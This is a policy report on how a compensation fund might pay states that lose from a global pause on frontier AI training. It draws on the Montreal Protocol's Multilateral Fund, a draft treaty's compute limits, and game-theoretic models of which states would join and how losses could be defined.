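# Compensation funds for states bearing the costs of a global AI pause

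## What the fund would pay for, and what has been proposed so far

A compensation fund for an AI pause would pay states that lose by joining an agreement to stop training the most capable AI systems. No such fund exists, and nobody appears to have published a full design for one. The closest working model is the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Economists call such a transfer a side payment, meaning money or another benefit that makes an agreement worth joining for a state that would otherwise lose by it.

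An AI pause is an international agreement under which states stop training AI systems above an agreed limit but may keep using existing ones. A state that keeps using its existing systems also keeps the income from them, so a fund has no reason to replace that income and can be smaller.

### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers. Training uses computation to build or modify a model, repeatedly adjusting those numbers to improve its performance. Inference runs a finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing a program. Both can use the same specialised chips, which data centres hold by the thousand. "Compute" refers to these chips and data centres, and also to the amount of computation they supply.

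Training limits cap the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations by a computer, used to train a model. A limit might be 10^24 FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros. *Building the Pause Button*, by the campaign group PauseAI, gives an idea of the hardware involved. It puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 25,000 Nvidia chips costing $10,000 each, which comes to $250 million.

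For a worked-out pause, the text to read is a draft treaty of November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under the leadership of the United States and China, with a technical body to inspect chips and training runs. Its main rules are these:

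| Activity | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Further training of models older than the agreement | Prohibited above 10^23 FLOP |
| Inference on existing models | Allowed |
| Groups of chips above 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep them in declared, monitored facilities |
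| Making new AI chips | Allowed where inspectors can track the output |
| Selling AI chips to states outside the agreement | Presumption of denial |

The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues derived the sixteen-chip threshold from the training limits. On their assumptions, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an owner with fewer chips could not practically break the main prohibition.

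The limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two downloadable models from 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using all of them, but no company could train a successor on the same scale unless the technical body granted one of the exceptions that the draft reserves for safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

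Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals published since 2023 and found thresholds for regulation ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some would ban larger training runs, while others would only trigger audits or reserve those runs for a joint international laboratory. With a range this wide, any single estimate of the cost of a pause is suspect. A cap at 10^25 FLOP would affect a handful of rich developers, while a cap at 10^21 would also affect much smaller firms in many more countries, creating many more possible claimants.

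Other parts of the draft besides the training limit would also cost somebody money. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch it off. The agreement's governing council may cap the world's annual output of AI chips at a level that replaces worn-out ones and permits "modest expansion". The draft also restricts research into faster or more efficient AI chips, which could hurt a chip designer more than the training limit does, since customers replace last year's chips because this year's are better. Scher and colleagues expect these restrictions to last until the dangers are under control, potentially for decades.

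### What the draft offers to states that lose

Scher and colleagues provide for a budget. Under Article III, the members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, pay assessed contributions on a scale they set themselves. The money is for running the agreement, which means tracking chips, inspecting data centres and reviewing research. In Articles I to XI and their commentary, any payments to others besides the bodies that run the agreement go to private persons and firms, and none compensates a state for its losses.

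The largest of these private payments would go to chip owners. For the United States, the commentary cites the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. The clause has two weaknesses as a model for an international fund. First, it binds only one government, and only towards owners of property under its jurisdiction, so it would not cover a chip plant in Taiwan or a ministry in Nairobi. Second, the draft leaves chips in private hands. Owners who could no longer train large models on their chips would lose value without losing title, and it is far from clear that a clause about seizure would cover that loss.

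The fund could also pay researchers and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work, as a precedent for keeping AI experts employed. They also raise the possibility of rewarding whistleblowers, but warn that some governments may see this as paying citizens to act against their own country.

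The draft agreement would offer states inducements in kind, including security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Members could make and own AI chips under supervision, and the agreement would deny chips to non-members. If these measures fail, the draft provides for economic sanctions and, as a last resort, other means of disrupting a dangerous project.

A state will join only if it expects to be at least as well off inside the agreement as outside it, a condition called the participation constraint. An agreement can meet this condition by making membership better, as a side payment does, or by making staying out worse. The draft relies heavily on the second approach. A state outside loses its chip supply and may face sanctions, so even a costly membership can look better than staying out.

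Scher and colleagues think that a coalition containing both the United States and China could attract nearly all other states, partly through those two countries' influence and partly because governments would come to understand the danger. If a government really believes that it faces a 10% chance of human extinction, the figure they use, lost chip exports look small in comparison. But they concede that militarily and economically powerful states will join only if the agreement fits their security and economic interests. Some of the states with the most to lose are also hard to threaten. Withholding AI chips from the Netherlands would be difficult to use as a sanction, for example, because a Dutch company makes the machines needed to produce the best ones. Paying such a state may cost less than pressuring it, and is less likely to push it into building a rival supply chain. This case for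 a fund rests on reasoning about incentives, and no one has tested it on AI.

### Who would claim

Three groups of states have a plausible claim to compensation. The first is exporters of AI chips and the equipment for making them. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print them. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are among the few suppliers of the memory that AI chips need. The second group is states whose governments or companies have invested in data centres. Their loss depends on how much of the planned training work inference can replace, and could be small if demand for existing models keeps the data centres full. The third is developing countries that expected better AI to improve their medicine, schools or farming. Their loss is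 the hardest to measure because they would be giving up benefits they don't yet have, but it isn't necessarily the smallest.

The groups overlap. The United States and China, where most development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) takes place, would be the natural payers but could also present some of the largest claims. Scher and colleagues do not expect Taiwan to sign as an ordinary party, and suggest that it declare itself bound by the agreement, much as it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A fund open only to parties would then exclude Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips.

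### What other proposals offer

Most plans for slowing AI explain why states need a common agreement but give less attention to paying the ones that lose. PauseAI (2024) asks for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and accepts that no country will risk its competitive advantage for long if others carry on. In *Building the Pause Button*, the group explains that neglecting safety harms the whole world while the gains from speed stay local. Side payments are meant to solve this kind of problem. The page goes on to discuss chokepoints in the chip supply chain, verification methods and licences for using chips, but it offers losing states no money. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* also cites the ban on CFCs as proof that a treaty can stop a profitable technology. This is a good precedent, though the Montreal Protocol, which phased out these chemicals, was supported by a fund.

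A different approach is to share what AI produces. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, favour an international organisation that would oversee a moratorium above a compute limit and let the world share in the benefits of safe systems. This might satisfy a developing country that wanted better AI for its hospitals. It would do little for South Korea, because access to a shared model is worth about the same to a country that has lost a major export industry as to one that has lost nothing. Sharing benefits is therefore a poor substitute for compensation.

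Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty rather than an immediate pause. Developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits, and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. They list incentives among the processes on which such an agreement depends, but leave out global inequality and labour market effects because the proposals they review do not directly concern these issues. Under this design, no payments from a compensation fund would fall due until the institutes ordered a pause. Contributors would therefore be promising something closer to insurance than to an annual grant, and investors would keep building in the meantime.

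### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments have begun to discuss controlling frontier AI, but not stopping it. On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Twenty-two political leaders have endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The leaders ask companies for mandatory testing before release, and they ask governments for common standards and a system for sharing reports of serious incidents. They also ask United Nations members to explore a new institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

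None of this is binding or amounts to a pause. The closest the statement comes to compensation is a hope that countries in every region will have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, so that the gap in who benefits from AI does not widen. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France have not signed the statement.

Washington and Beijing agreed in late September to hold their own dialogue on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a line of communication for incidents. Before the two presidents met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the governments to compare methods for testing advanced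 models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Its clearest result on AI was an agreement between Trump and Xi, described by Bessent afterwards, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That claim needs caution because BigGo is an aggregator and the American and Chinese accounts in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) contain nothing so broad. Details of the incident channel were not yet settled that day, according to Veja's *O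 pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, and it is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate session.

Trump and Xi remain far apart on limiting AI itself. Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (his term for AI). Xi has called for more international cooperation and offered to help developing countries build up their AI capabilities, and he warned in July that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). His offer would spread AI and includes no commitment to restrain it. It does suggest that China might find it easier to defend in-kind help for poorer states than cash for rich chip exporters.

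The next occasion is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet again. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026), the United States, as host, has made AI innovation one of three main themes and left frameworks for redistributing wealth off the core agenda. Such a fund would require the United States to reverse its positions both on limiting AI and on paying other countries to accept the limit.

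## How the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund pays for compliance

The Multilateral Fund was created to persuade India and China to join the Montreal Protocol. The 1987 treaty committed its members to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. By June 1990 it had about 60 parties, which already accounted for over 90% of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). But India and China had more than a third of the world's population, and negotiators worried that if the two countries industrialised with CFCs, their emissions could undo the cuts elsewhere.

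### The London bargain

At a conference in 1989, the two governments had blamed developed countries for most of the damage and said they would not sign unless those countries paid much of the cost of switching, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conferees Optimistic About New Ozone-Layer Controls* (1990). In May 1990 the United States refused to provide new money, arguing that the World Bank already had enough. Its closest allies, including Margaret Thatcher, protested, and the White House reversed its position days before talks opened in London.

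Negotiators thought that the first three years would cost about $240 million. But the pledges listed in *Appendices to Decision II/8*, from the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, come to only $53.3 million a year, or $160 million for 1991 to 1993. The other $80 million seems to have depended on whether India and China joined. UNEP recorded that Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. In June 1991 China announced that it would accede, and the same meeting raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. The $40 million increase equalled China's own estimate of what it would need, which was close to UNEP's figure. Contributors had therefore made part of their offer conditional on the holdouts joining, and risked little if the holdouts refused.

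India wanted technology as well as money because it was concerned that Western companies would own the substitutes and set the price. UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) largely addressed this concern by proposing that developing countries' obligation to comply should be "subject to" financial help and the transfer of technology. Negotiators argued over the wording for several days. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported that, once they had settled it, India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, said she would urge her government to join, a day after China had made a similar announcement. The same meeting replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000 in the industrialised countries.

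One major contributor, unnamed in the official report, agreed to the Fund but said it should not set a precedent. The founding text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8*, is likewise "without prejudice" to arrangements on other environmental issues. Anyone who cites the Fund in AI negotiations should expect the same reservation.

### Who qualifies and which costs count

An Article 5 country is a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year when it joined the treaty. These countries received ten extra years to comply and access to the Fund. Developing countries above that limit were expected to pay into the Fund, and the 1990 scale assigned contributions to Singapore, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. A delegate in London complained that his country's consumption per head left it between the two groups. Bahrain and the Emirates have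 since become Article 5 countries.

For countries that qualify, the Fund must meet "all agreed incremental costs". Incremental cost is the extra cost that compliance causes, net of savings, compared with what the country would otherwise have spent. The word "agreed" keeps the promise from being open-ended, because a committee decides which costs to accept. Its starting point is an indicative list, which the parties adopted in 1990. The list includes:

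- converting factories, with the patents, designs and retraining that this requires;
- higher operating costs, but only for a transition period;
- replacing or modifying users' equipment before it wears out;
- retiring a plant early or leaving it idle, where no other capacity replaces it.

The list does not include lost sales. The principles that precede it mention export revenue, but only as something a well-chosen project should help the country keep. Under these principles, assessors should consider whether a plant could make something else, so that the country abandons less capital and loses fewer exports. This would be a discouraging model for South Korea or Taiwan, since most of their claim under an AI pause would be for exports they could no longer sell.

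Countries disagreed from early on about whether the Fund should cover forgone growth. A paper for the tenth meeting of the parties' working group, published by the Ozone Secretariat, argued that the Fund should also pay for new capacity to meet rising demand. Its argument was that developing countries would have built the extra factories with the old chemicals if there had been no Protocol, so the added expense of building clean ones was a cost of the treaty. India and Malaysia proposed changing the list of eligible costs, and the parties referred their proposal to the working group in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/18*. A developing country that sought compensation for the gains it expected from better AI would be making a more ambitious version of this argument, because India and Malaysia could point to refrigerators that people were already buying.

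### How the Fund prices a project

The calculation starts with the capital cost of conversion, adds the extra operating cost for the transition period, and subtracts savings. The amounts below are illustrative and are for an imaginary refrigerator factory that uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment, licence and retraining | $550,000 |
| Dearer coolant, $80,000 a year for two years | + $160,000 |
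| Energy savings, $30,000 a year for two years | − $60,000 |
| Incremental cost | $650,000 |
| Deduction for a foreign owner's 20% share | − $130,000 |
| Eligible cost | $520,000 |
| Eligible cost per kilogram of CFCs | $10.40 |

The last line matters because the Fund sets ceilings, called cost-effectiveness thresholds, on what it will pay to eliminate a kilogram of a chemical in each industry. If the ceiling for refrigerators were $9 per kilogram, this factory could receive at most $450,000 and its owners would have to pay the other $70,000, which would give them a reason to look for a cheaper conversion.

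The evidence suggests that the ceilings have not become a standard price, with every applicant asking for the maximum. In *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), the parties' expert advisers, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), costed the remaining work on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the milder chemicals that replaced many CFCs and that the Protocol is now phasing out in turn. The work for 2027 to 2029 in the industries that use HCFCs would cost $549 million if manufacturing projects cost what the guidelines allow, and $428 million, or 22% less, if they cost what such projects have averaged in the past.

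The deduction for foreign ownership dates from the drafts of 1990, when UNEP proposed that payments to private companies should take account of owners in developed countries. TEAP allows for it by taking 15% off its estimates for manufacturing. The effect could be much larger in AI, because American companies own many of the data centres in other countries, and under this rule the host state could not claim for their share of the loss.

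### Who approves the payments

An Executive Committee of fourteen members controls the money. Seven come from Article 5 countries and seven from other countries, and the chair alternates between the two groups each year. The committee tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority in each group. When all fourteen members vote, a proposal needs ten votes, including at least four from each group, so any four members of one group can block a payment.

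The Fund gives donors and recipients equal voting power, whereas donors usually keep more control. *Financing environmental policies in the South*, an analysis of the Fund's early work, calls this "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". Equal voting power gives recipients a say over the rules for claims, while contributors can still refuse claims they consider inflated. The committee risks deadlock, but it has approved more than 10,000 projects.

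A government prepares a country programme showing where it uses the chemicals and how it intends to stop. Under the 1990 rules, the committee considers the programme and decides on any project with agreed costs above $500,000. International agencies, including the World Bank and the UN Development Programme, help carry out the work. For multi-year plans, the committee releases the money in instalments as the country meets its targets.

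### Paying producers to close

Most of the Fund's projects help factories switch from using one chemical to using another. Factories that make the chemical being phased out, however, lose their product. The indicative list covers them under "premature retirement or enforced idleness", and on this basis the Fund has paid for the closure of CFC production in China and now pays for that of HCFC production there. China's HCFC plan is in its third stage, which TEAP expects to need $23.5 million in 2027 to 2029 and the same amount in the following three years. The plan is the only HCFC production project in the Fund's current business plan.

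This part of the Fund's work is the most similar to paying a chip maker, since in both cases a company with a working plant and willing customers loses its business because of a treaty. Two features of the arrangement would matter to a company such as TSMC.

The Fund pays for compliance, so a producer that already complies gets no money to close plants. China and India both make hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), newer coolants that don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The parties agreed to reduce HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Both countries already produce well below their coming limits, so for 2027 to 2029 TEAP budgets only for preparing plans, not for investment. By the same logic, a chip maker whose output stayed below a world cap would receive nothing, even if it had hoped to expand.

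Chemical producers can also sell substitutes. China, for example, lost HCFC sales but makes the HFCs that replaced HCFCs in many uses. A chip plant could switch to processors for phones and cars, but it would recover only part of its income because AI chips are so profitable. A fund that followed the Montreal list would subtract the plant's earnings from its new products and negotiate with the owner over the remainder.

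### What it has cost

By the end of 2025 the Fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to TEAP. That is about $423,000 per project. Governments refill the Fund every three years in a round called a replenishment. The three-year budgets stayed between $450 million and $573 million from 1994 to 2023, according to the Fund's own table. The 2024–2026 budget rose to $965 million, though nearly half of that was left over from earlier years.

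In May 2026, TEAP estimated that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029. In Bangkok in July, some parties objected that TEAP had relied on the maximum consumption the treaty allows and wanted it to use countries' actual consumption instead, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 July 2026* (2026). allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reported that TEAP later lowered the range slightly, to between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. The Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties settled on $695 million at their November meeting in Kigali.

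| | 2024–2026 | 2027–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| New contributions | $525.6 million | $360 million |
| Carried over from earlier years | $428.7 million | $335 million |
| Interest | $10.7 million | None listed |
| Total | $965 million | $695 million |

The total is 57% of the lower end of TEAP's revised range. New contributions fell by almost a third and are smaller than in any period since the Fund's first three years, even before inflation. The Secretariat calls the support "adequate", while many delegates said that the sum did not match their needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The contributors had a point, since the Fund has $335 million unspent and is not yet short of cash. Still, the outcome shows that governments can agree to pay far less than experts estimate is needed, even under a well-established treaty. TEAP's indicative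 funding figures for 2033 to 2035, more than forty years after the Fund began, are still between $600 million and $700 million.

### Whether the money made the difference

The Protocol's parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the head of the Ozone Secretariat. The Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) records that almost all of them also met their first HFC targets, and that HFC production and consumption in Article 5 countries began to fall in 2023. It is harder to establish how much of this the Fund caused. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) attributes the treaty's success "in large part" to the Fund, but IGSD is an advocacy institute and published the report just before governments were due to decide on the Fund's budget.

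It would be difficult to test the fund's effect cleanly, because every Article 5 country could apply for money, and all of them faced the same trade rules and gained access to the same new chemicals over roughly the same years. No comparable group of countries implemented the treaty without a fund. That leaves comparing how well the rival explanations fit the facts.

Trade restrictions also gave countries a reason to join. Article 4 of the Protocol required parties to stop importing CFCs from states outside the treaty from 1990, and the London Amendment banned exports to those states from 1993. The restrictions also covered goods containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A small country that imported its CFCs would have found it very hard to stay out, but India and China could make their own and had huge home markets. They knew about the trade rules in 1989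 and still refused to sign, then changed their minds in the same weeks that the money was offered. This is the best evidence that the Fund mattered, although it concerns only two countries, and India also obtained the terms it wanted on technology in the same week.

Cheap substitutes are another explanation, and China's own estimate supports it. If $40 million would cover the first three years for a country of more than a billion people, switching cannot have been very expensive. The companies that made the old chemicals also stood to gain from the new ones, because a ban on a product that anyone can make helps a company with a patented replacement. By 1990 chemical manufacturers were investing millions of dollars in replacements, and delegates in London warned against letting a few enterprises make "exorbitant profits" from protecting the environment.

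These explanations are largely compatible. Substitutes kept compliance costs low enough for a modest fund to cover, and the trade rules made it expensive to refuse the money. India and China probably would not have joined when they did without the Fund. But the Fund cannot explain most of the early reductions, because the countries that had joined before it existed were responsible for over 90% of the problem, and the largest of them received nothing from it.

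### What carries over to AI chips

The Multilateral Fund's institutions would be the easiest part to copy. A fund for an AI pause could have a committee with equal seats and a double majority, a negotiated list of costs, and an expert panel to estimate the next budget. It could also follow the conditional offer of 1990, with the first members committing a basic sum and promising more once the main chip-exporting states had bound themselves to the pause.

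A fund for an AI pause could set a ceiling on what it paid for each H100-equivalent that an owner had to switch off, instead of for each kilogram. The draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute already counts chips in this unit. This would work for data centres, but it would not help to price a developing country's loss of future benefits, which has no physical unit.

The Multilateral Fund can limit operating payments to a transition period because a refrigerator factory that gives up CFCs goes on making refrigerators, and after a few years its costs are close to normal. An AI pause allows no similar conversion. A company that stops a training run can't switch to a safer process for producing the more capable model, because the treaty forbids the model itself. Income from inference may cover part of the company's loss, but the rest continues for as long as the pause does.

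Without a replacement product, the industry also has less reason to support the treaty. Chemical companies could expect to sell the next coolant, but Nvidia would have no such prospect if the pause also restricted research into better chips. Trade restrictions would also be less effective, because some of the key suppliers in AI would be outside the treaty until they joined. In 1990 the Protocol's members controlled nearly all the supply and could cut off outsiders.

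The Multilateral Fund's low cost is also a poor guide to what a fund for an AI pause would cost. All the money it approved in 35 years would have bought about seventeen sets of the chips that trained GPT-4, at PauseAI's estimate of $250 million a set.

Of the Multilateral Fund's rules, the one on eligibility would suit an AI fund least. The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries, on the reasoning that they did little to damage the ozone layer and could least afford to repair it. An AI fund would also have to pay some rich states with large chip industries. One is the Netherlands, home of the chip-equipment maker ASML, which was listed as a contributor to the Multilateral Fund in 1990 with a pledge of about $1 million a year. Another is Taiwan, which is not a party to the Protocol.

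## Deciding which states and which losses qualify

A fund can pay the states that would refuse to join without the money, or the states that the pause harms. The Multilateral Fund rarely had to choose between these criteria, since India and China were both poor and indispensable to the agreement. Under an AI pause, the two criteria select different states. A rich chip exporter might be able to block the whole agreement, while a poor country might lose a great deal and be unable to block it.

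### When a state will join

As a formula, the participation constraint is:

B + T ≥ C

B is the benefit a state expects from lower risk, T is the transfer it receives (negative if it pays), and C is what the pause costs it. The following example uses four invented states and illustrative amounts in billions of dollars a year. It assumes at first that the pause happens only if all four join.

| State | Benefit | Cost | Net | Net if benefits halve |
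|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arden, a leading AI developer | 100 | 60 | +40 | −10 |
| Brenna, rich with little AI industry | 50 | 10 | +40 | +15 |
| Corvia, a chip exporter | 20 | 65 | −45 | −55 |
| Delmar, a developing country | 10 | 20 | −10 | −15 |
| Total | 180 | 155 | +25 | −65 |

Arden and Brenna gain 80 between them, and Corvia and Delmar lose 55. A fund of 55 would make all four willing to join and leave a surplus of 25 to share. If governments came to think the danger half as great, the benefits would halve and the costs would stay the same. Arden would then lose from the pause too, and Brenna's gain of 15 could not cover the other three states' losses of 80. Transfers only move money between states, so no fund can make every state willing to join a pause whose total cost exceeds its total benefit. In this example, a 14% fall in the perceived benefit would remove the surplus.

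Free-riding makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose the other three could keep the pause going without Brenna, and Brenna would still get nine-tenths of its benefit from the pause. It would then gain 45 outside the agreement and pay nothing, compared with 40 inside it before contributing anything. To keep Brenna in, the others would have to leave it with at least 45, but the whole agreement yields only 25.

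However, Brenna's position is weaker than it looks. If its absence cut everyone's benefit by a tenth, Arden's gain of 30 would not cover the 58 that Corvia and Delmar would lose, so there would be no pause for Brenna to benefit from. A treaty that entered into force only after Brenna had ratified and paid would remove the temptation to stay out at the start. But once Corvia had closed its plants, Brenna could still stop paying in the hope that the others would carry on. In *Modesty pays*, Finus (2004) criticises the leading models of treaty payments for neglecting free-rider problems that involve donors.

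### Whether payments can enlarge a treaty

The standard theory of these payments comes from research on pollution treaties. *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1993) models identical countries that each decide whether to join a group that cuts emissions. A group is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Stable groups exist but are usually small, because outsiders benefit from the cleaner air without cutting their own emissions.

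The members of a small group might use their gains to pay an outsider to join. Carraro and Siniscalco prove that this fails if nobody can make a binding promise. In a stable group, an outsider does better by staying out than by joining without payment. Once the outsider has joined, each original member would also do better outside the group, and having to help fund the payment gives it another reason to leave.

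Binding promises let a group pay more countries to join. In an example from Carraro and Siniscalco, a stable group of three countries can pay four more to join if the three commit to staying. If about 60% of all countries commit, they can pay all the others to join. These results hold when outsiders do not respond to the members' cuts by polluting more. The stronger that response, the fewer countries the group can pay to join, until it can pay none.

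Carraro and Siniscalco thought that CFCs and carbon dioxide probably belonged to the favourable case, but AI may not. When the leaders stop training, an outsider has a better chance of overtaking them and can recruit researchers who no longer have frontier work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, warns that even a few such recruits could give outside programmes disproportionate capability. Payments would therefore have to come with controls on chips and research.

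The economist Scott Barrett offered a more hopeful result in "International Cooperation for Sale" (2001), in which countries differ sharply from one another. Some would plainly never join without payment, so the others cannot expect them to join for free. "Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?" (Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, 2008) tested the idea in a more general model with two types of country. When all countries were identical, no agreement could hold together with more than three members. Differences in the cost of cutting emissions barely raised that number, even with payments, but differences in the harm from pollution raised it a great deal. The more the worst-affected countries stood to suffer, the more partners one or two of them could afford to pay. The gains still had to outweigh each recipient's temptation to free-ride.

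Finus and McGinty (2015), who let states differ in both costs and benefits in any combination, likewise found that such differences can help cooperation. For AI, the relevant differences would lie mostly in what governments believe about the danger, since a global catastrophe would reach all of them. Payments would therefore go from the states most afraid of advanced AI to those least afraid of it.

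These models apply only partly to an AI pause. In them, a tonne of pollution avoided in one country is as good as a tonne avoided in another, so payers can buy cuts wherever they are cheapest. An AI coalition can't choose its members by price, because it needs the few states that control the chip supply, and a pause is expensive for those states.

### How payment rewards reluctance

Once a fund exists, a government that would have joined without payment has a reason to hold out for it. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge discuss a model by Michael Hoel and Kerstin Schneider in which the prospect of payment shrinks the largest stable coalition. They attribute this result to how Hoel and Schneider represented social pressure to join, so a fund could have this effect but would not necessarily.

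Governments that do need payment have a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppose Arden and Brenna know that Corvia's net loss is either 30 or 45, but not which. If they offer 45, they may overpay by 15, but if they offer 30, Corvia may not take part. Carraro and Siniscalco suggest adding a premium to the payment to make an honest claim worthwhile.

Kerr (1995), in *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, analysed how a group of rich countries should contract with one outsider that knows its own costs better than they do. An outsider with low costs ends up with a surplus, while one with the highest possible costs gets only enough to join. The contract works better if both sides sign before the outsider learns its costs and if the outsider makes an up-front payment that binds it to the deal. A chip exporter could do both by agreeing to a schedule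 of payments before anyone knows how the market will respond to a pause and by lodging a deposit, though a poor country would struggle to raise the deposit.

Auditors could at least check a company's sales, but not how seriously a government takes the risk of catastrophe, even though a low B justifies a larger transfer just as well as a high C does.

### When the leader would have to be paid

Treaty funds are usually based on the assumption that rich, advanced states pay and others receive. Aarne and Petrie (2025) raise a different possibility in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on a proposed security processor that would provide proof of how an AI chip's owner has used it. In an appendix, they model two rival powers that can either keep an agreement on AI or race.

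They give the agreement a value of 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth W, and losing it is worth nothing. An uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability D, which is also worth nothing to both. If a state's chance of winning is P, it prefers the agreement when:

W × (1 − D) × P < 1

In their main example, Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5 and D at 10%, so a state keeps the agreement unless its chance of winning exceeds 74%. They apply the same reasoning to a state deciding whether to join, and think that even a leader with an 80% chance of winning might join on plausible values. On the values in their example, that leader would not join, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than the agreement. It would join only if D were above about 17%.

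Aarne and Petrie add that the laggard could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. They do not calculate how large the concessions must be, but the arithmetic is simple if value can pass between the two sides without loss. The laggard, with a 20% chance of winning, expects 0.27 from a race and 1 from the agreement, so it could give up the 0.08 that the leader needs and remain far better off. If winning were worth 2, the leader would need 0.44, and the laggard would still gain after giving that up. At 2.5, the leader would need more than the laggard stood to gain, so no concession would work.

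These scores do not measure money. Aarne and Petrie also concede that treating defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, and that correcting this could make racing more tempting. Still, the model gives a reason why the United States, if it believed it was well ahead, might expect China to compensate it for restraint, perhaps with trade terms or a larger American share of permitted computing. A contribution scale based only on national income would not account for this.

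### Four definitions of a loss

A fund also has to decide what counts as a loss. Suppose a hypothetical chip plant has a book value of $10 billion and earns $4 billion a year from AI chips. A five-year pause ends that business. The owner spends $2 billion converting the plant to make phone processors, which earn $1.5 billion a year, and the plant is now worth $6 billion.

| Definition | What the fund counts | Five-year total |
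|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | Conversion of the plant | $2 billion |
| Written-off investment | Fall in the plant's value | $4 billion |
| Lost profit | $4 billion a year, less $1.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Forgone growth | Planned profit of $8 billion a year, less $1.5 billion | $32.5 billion |

The highest figure is sixteen times the lowest, for the same plant and the same pause. The definitions also overlap, because a plant's value depends on the profit that buyers expect from it. A fund that paid for both the fall in value and the lost profit would pay twice for the same loss.

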